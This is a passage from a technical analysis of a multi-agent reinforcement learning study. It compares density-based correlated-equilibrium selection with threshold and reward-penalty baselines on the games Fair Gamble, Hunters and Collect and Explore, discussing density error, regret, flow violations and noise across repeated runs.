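| Hunters | Keep at least two hunters in the village | Have at most one hunter on guard 10% of the time | Hunter 1 hunts as often as the other two combined |
| Collect and Explore | Agent 1 never goes out | Agent 1 goes out 10% of the time | Agent 1 explores as often as the other two combined |

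Most of these requirements don't conflict with equilibrium. In Fair Gamble, every expected reward is zero whatever the gamblers do, so every joint policy is an equilibrium. In Collect and Explore, the team does best when any one agent explores and the others collect, so a device can divide the exploring in any proportion without giving anyone a reason to disobey. In these six tasks, a perfect method would have a density error of about zero and no regret.

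The same is probably true of two tasks in Hunters, though the rules don't make clear who loses the 3. If a hunter that leaves its post also loses 3, the hunters can take turns leaving, with one out and two on guard in every round. A second hunter that left would gain at most 1 and lose 3. Taking turns meets the safety requirement, and it also meets the fairness requirement if hunter 1 takes every other turn. Only the frequency requirement in Hunters clearly conflicts with the rewards.

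### How the experiment measured success

Both baselines use the correlated Q-learning of Greenwald and colleagues with the utilitarian rule, which picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Several equilibria can tie under this rule. In a two-stage game in *Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem*, for example, three equilibria and all their averages have the same highest total. Fair Gamble is an extreme case of such a tie.

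The penalty baseline subtracts 1.5 from the reward for each visit to an undesired state in Fair Gamble and Hunters, and 0.5 in Collect and Explore. Zhang and colleagues used this baseline only for safety because they knew of no standard version for the other requirements. The threshold baseline adds a limit on the density error to the linear program. The tight version allows an error of 0.05, while the loose version allows 5 in Fair Gamble and Hunters and 25 in Collect and Explore. Every method used a discount factor of 0.99 and 250 iterations, and the learning rate fell from 0.3 to 0.001.

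The experiment reports three numbers for each method:

- The density error, out of a total of 100 discounted visits.
- The largest weighted regret, which is regret multiplied by how often the agent receives the advice. A value of 0.3 could mean a gain of 0.01 on advice that comes 30 times, or a gain of 3 on advice that comes 0.1 times.
- The largest violation of the flow constraints.

The weighted regret uses the action values from after the last iteration, so it can be positive when those values are still changing, even if the policy satisfied every condition in the linear program.

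Adding up the flow constraints for all states shows how much a violation can distort the density error. If the violations add up to $e$, the visits in the table add up to $100(1 + e)$, so a violation of 0.46 in one state, with none elsewhere, gives 146 visits instead of 100.

### Density errors in three runs and in twenty

The table shows the average density error over the original three runs, then over 20 runs. Brackets mark density errors that mean very little because the flow violations are so large.

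| Task | Selection | Threshold 0.05 | Loose threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble, safety | 1.2 → 8.1 | (8.3 → 5.7) | (9.7 → 6.5) | 17.7 → 8.7 |
| Fair Gamble, frequency | 8.7 → 9.6 | (6.1 → 5.7) | (5.7 → 6.2) | |
| Fair Gamble, fairness | 33.0 → 23.5 | (0.5 → 3.1) | (8.8 → 8.5) | |
| Hunters, safety | 14.1 → 11.5 | 2.3 → 1.2 | 2.1 → 2.3 | 0.8 → 1.7 |
| Hunters, frequency | 3.6 → 7.7 | 0.05 → 2.6 | 5.0 → 5.4 | |
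| Hunters, fairness | 4.4 → 2.8 | 2.3 → 1.3 | 2.2 → 1.0 | |
| Collect and Explore, safety | 0.4 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 16.8 → 13.9 | 23.8 → 20.7 |
| Collect and Explore, frequency | 7.6 → 11.4 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 11.9 → 10.8 | |
| Collect and Explore, fairness | 0.002 → 4.3 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 9.7 → 12.0 | |

In the original three runs, selection had the lowest density error in two of the nine tasks. Both tasks are among the four that Zhang and colleagues highlight as fair comparisons because the other two measures are similar for some of the methods. Neither result holds up over 20 runs.

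For safety in Fair Gamble, the gap between selection and the penalty shrinks from 16.5 to 0.7. The standard deviation is about 14 for both methods, so the difference over 20 runs has a standard error of about 4.5. With three runs per method, the standard error would be about 12, so chance could easily account for the original gap. The original error of 1.2 also came with a flow violation of 0.46, which alone could distort the densities by more than the gap between the methods.

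For fairness in Collect and Explore, the order reverses. Selection's average error rises from 0.002 to 4.3, while the tight threshold's rises only from 0.05 to 0.07. Selection's standard deviation is about twice its mean, which implies that at least one of the 20 runs had an error of about 20, because the largest of a set of non-negative numbers is at least the mean of their squares divided by their mean. A designer who got that run would have a very unfair policy in a game where perfect fairness is possible without losing any reward.

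Averaged over 20 runs, selection's density error is the highest in six of the nine tasks and the lowest in none. This count is somewhat unfair to selection because it includes the bracketed threshold errors in Fair Gamble. Without them, selection has a slightly lower error than the penalty in Fair Gamble's safety task and no reliable competitor in that game's other two tasks. In each of the six tasks from the other games, at least one threshold method has a lower error than selection.

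The 20 runs don't include all of the original three. For safety in Collect and Explore, the penalty's weighted regret averaged 1.43 over the original three runs, a total of 4.3, but 0.07 over the 20 runs, a total of 1.4. The appendix doesn't give the size of the penalty, so the settings may also have changed.

### Noise in a game where nothing matters

Since every policy in Fair Gamble is an equilibrium, selection should be able to choose one with no density error. Selection's average errors of 8 to 23 probably come from noise in the estimated action values. The true values are all zero, but the estimates are not, because wins and losses are random. The linear program treats any difference between the estimates, however small, as a real reason to prefer one action.

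Suppose each gambler has only two numbers to choose from. Gambler 2's estimated values are the exact opposite of gambler 1's, which are as follows.

| | Gambler 2: low | Gambler 2: high |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler 1: low | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Gambler 1: high | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The game with these payoffs has only one correlated equilibrium, in which gambler 1 chooses low with probability 4/7 and gambler 2 chooses low with probability 2/7. Gambler 1 therefore chooses low while gambler 2 chooses high in 41% of rounds. If that combination leads to the gamble with the highest stake, the designer can't avoid that gamble, because the program has no other policy to choose. Estimates a hundred times smaller would give the same equilibrium, so reducing the noise would not help unless it disappeared completely.

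The two gamblers' estimates are exact opposites if they start at zero, because each sampled outcome then changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues don't report the starting values or the estimates, so this explanation is an inference.

It would also explain why the thresholds did so badly in this game. If noise leaves only one policy and that policy exceeds the threshold, the program has no solution, and the solver may return a table that breaks some of the conditions. In the 20 runs of Fair Gamble, the average flow violation was between 6.8 and 13.5 for the thresholds and below 0.5 for selection. The probabilities of the starting states add up to only 1, so the thresholds' violations are very large. Selection is less vulnerable because its density requirement can't make the program unsolvable.

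The density errors are direct evidence that the solver often failed to meet the thresholds, because they come from the same table of visits that the threshold is supposed to limit. The average error over 20 runs exceeds 0.05 in all nine tasks under the tight threshold, and exceeds the allowed value in four tasks under the loose one. The baseline therefore often returned policies that a real constrained method would reject.

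### Which method stays closest to equilibrium

Selection does better on weighted regret. The table again shows averages over three runs and over 20.

| Task | Selection | Threshold 0.05 | Loose threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble, safety | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.18 |
| Fair Gamble, frequency | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.22 → 0.34 | 0.23 → 0.22 | |
| Fair Gamble, fairness | 0.03 → 0.12 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.11 → 0.15 | |
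| Hunters, safety | 0.04 → 0.03 | 9.17 → 4.33 | 0.48 → 1.05 | 0.84 → 2.81 |
| Hunters, frequency | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.23 → 0.91 | 0.18 → 0.70 | |
| Hunters, fairness | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 1.69 | 1.18 → 1.32 | |
| Collect and Explore, safety | 0.002 → 0.22 | 1.27 → 3.49 | 0.42 → 0.58 | 1.43 → 0.07 |
| Collect and Explore, frequency | 0.003 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.001 → 0.07 | |
| Collect and Explore, fairness | 0.001 → 0.31 | 0.002 → 0.27 | 6.70 → 1.31 | |

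Selection has the lowest average regret in seven of the nine tasks, both over three runs and over 20. But over 20 runs, three of those seven are Fair Gamble tasks, where the true regret is zero for every policy, so the differences are noise. In the Collect and Explore frequency task, selection's advantage is only 0.04. Only the three Hunters tasks give clear evidence that selection stays closer to equilibrium. Its regret in them is a tenth to a hundredth of the other methods' regret, or less.

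Hunters is also where the methods differ most in what they give up. For safety, the four methods line up over 20 runs so that each reduction in the density error comes with more regret:

| Method | Density error | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 11.5 | 0.03 |
| Threshold of 5 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| Penalty | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Under selection, the village has fewer than two hunters more than a tenth of the time, but the hunters have almost no reason to disobey. Under the tight threshold, the village is short of hunters about a tenth as often. But if the advice with the largest regret is given, say, 50 times, a hunter could gain about 0.09 each time by ignoring it. As with reward modification, the low density error is more useful if the designer holds the policies fixed after training than if the hunters keep learning.

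The figures for the reward penalty are less reliable than the others. Its average flow violation was 4.3, with a standard deviation of 18.4. By the same calculation as before, a single run must account for more than 90% of the total violation, so the method probably failed completely in that run.

This trade-off may be due more to the algorithms than to the game. If turn-taking is an equilibrium, as it seems to be, the hunters could have had a density error of about zero and no regret. None of the methods found such a policy reliably, possibly because the result depends on the initial action values.

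Zhang and colleagues also ran the penalty method nine more times on safety tasks and measured regret with and without the penalty. In seven of these runs, the agents had more to gain from disobeying in the original game than in the game with the penalty. This fits the theory that a penalty can produce an equilibrium of the penalized game only, but they don't report how large the differences were.

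In Collect and Explore, the penalty failed in a different way. Agents 2 and 3 can explore just as well as agent 1, so even a tiny penalty should keep agent 1 at home if the action values are correct. But agent 1's average density outside was 20.7, although the agents had very little regret. The penalty probably failed because the method didn't learn the right values, rather than because the penalty was too small.

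### Behaviour in single runs

Density errors are based on expected visits, so Zhang and colleagues also plotted a few individual runs of policies from density-based selection. Under the safety requirement, visits to undesired states were rare. Under the frequency requirement, most runs gradually approached the target share, though a few ended further away. Under the fairness requirement, visits were balanced within 30 steps and stayed balanced for the remaining 220.

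These plots suggest that the fair policies did not resemble Repeat, in which one driver always goes. But they show only a few runs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the average gap in single runs, so the tables don't show how often a policy with a small density error leads to an unbalanced run.

Another set of plots shows that the density error fluctuates early in learning and then settles, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to changes in the action values. The errors in Collect and Explore show that it can settle even when the algorithm hasn't found the best equilibrium.

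The methods needed similar amounts of computing time. On average over the nine tasks, selection and the tight threshold took almost the same time, and the loose threshold took about a quarter less.

### What a better comparison would need

All three games have two or three agents and at most nine joint actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of the methods would work in a larger game. Zhang and colleagues tested only one penalty size in each game, so it isn't clear how much better a well-chosen penalty would do. They also used the same SciPy solver for all the methods, so some of the failures may be due to the solver rather than the methods. They call their penalty "risk-sensitive", but it is a fixed amount, and they didn't test agents with a conservative objective. They don't report the agents' rewards either, so it isn't clear how much reward the agents lost under each method.

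The threshold baseline is a weak test of constrained methods. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) had already presented an algorithm for games with limits that uses Lagrange multipliers to penalize violations. The paper defines a version of correlated equilibrium for these games and proves that it has no duality gap, unlike the example from Alatur and colleagues, where agents choose independently. The remaining violation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many iterations. One version of the algorithm also has a bound on the number of samples, but the bound grows with the ninth power of the game's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 512.

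Zhang and colleagues published animated demonstrations of their algorithm on GitHub, but no one seems to have independently replicated the comparison. Later work on related problems, such as Gemp and colleagues', uses different games, so its results can't confirm or correct these numbers.

A new comparison on the same games would take little effort, and some of the problems are easy to fix. It could calculate the final policy's true densities from the flow constraints, which are linear equations once the policy is fixed, instead of reading the density error from the solver's table. Starting each method from several initial values would show how much those values affect the results. Fair Gamble and Collect and Explore have equilibria with no density error, so each method's result in those games could be compared with a known best.

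For Hunters, Gan and Majumdar's method could in principle calculate how small the density error can be in equilibria that use memory, but the bound on its running time is even less practical with three agents than with two.

Yorulmaz and Başar handle the trade-off between a designer's objective and the agents' incentives more directly. Their mediator runs two learning algorithms against each other. One searches for recommendations that serve the mediator's objective, and the other searches for the deviations that would benefit the agents most. Yorulmaz and Başar prove bounds on how far the result falls short of the best achievable objective value and on how much agents could still gain by disobeying. Both bounds depend on the error in the estimated gains, so they account for the kind of noise that probably caused the trouble in Fair Gamble.
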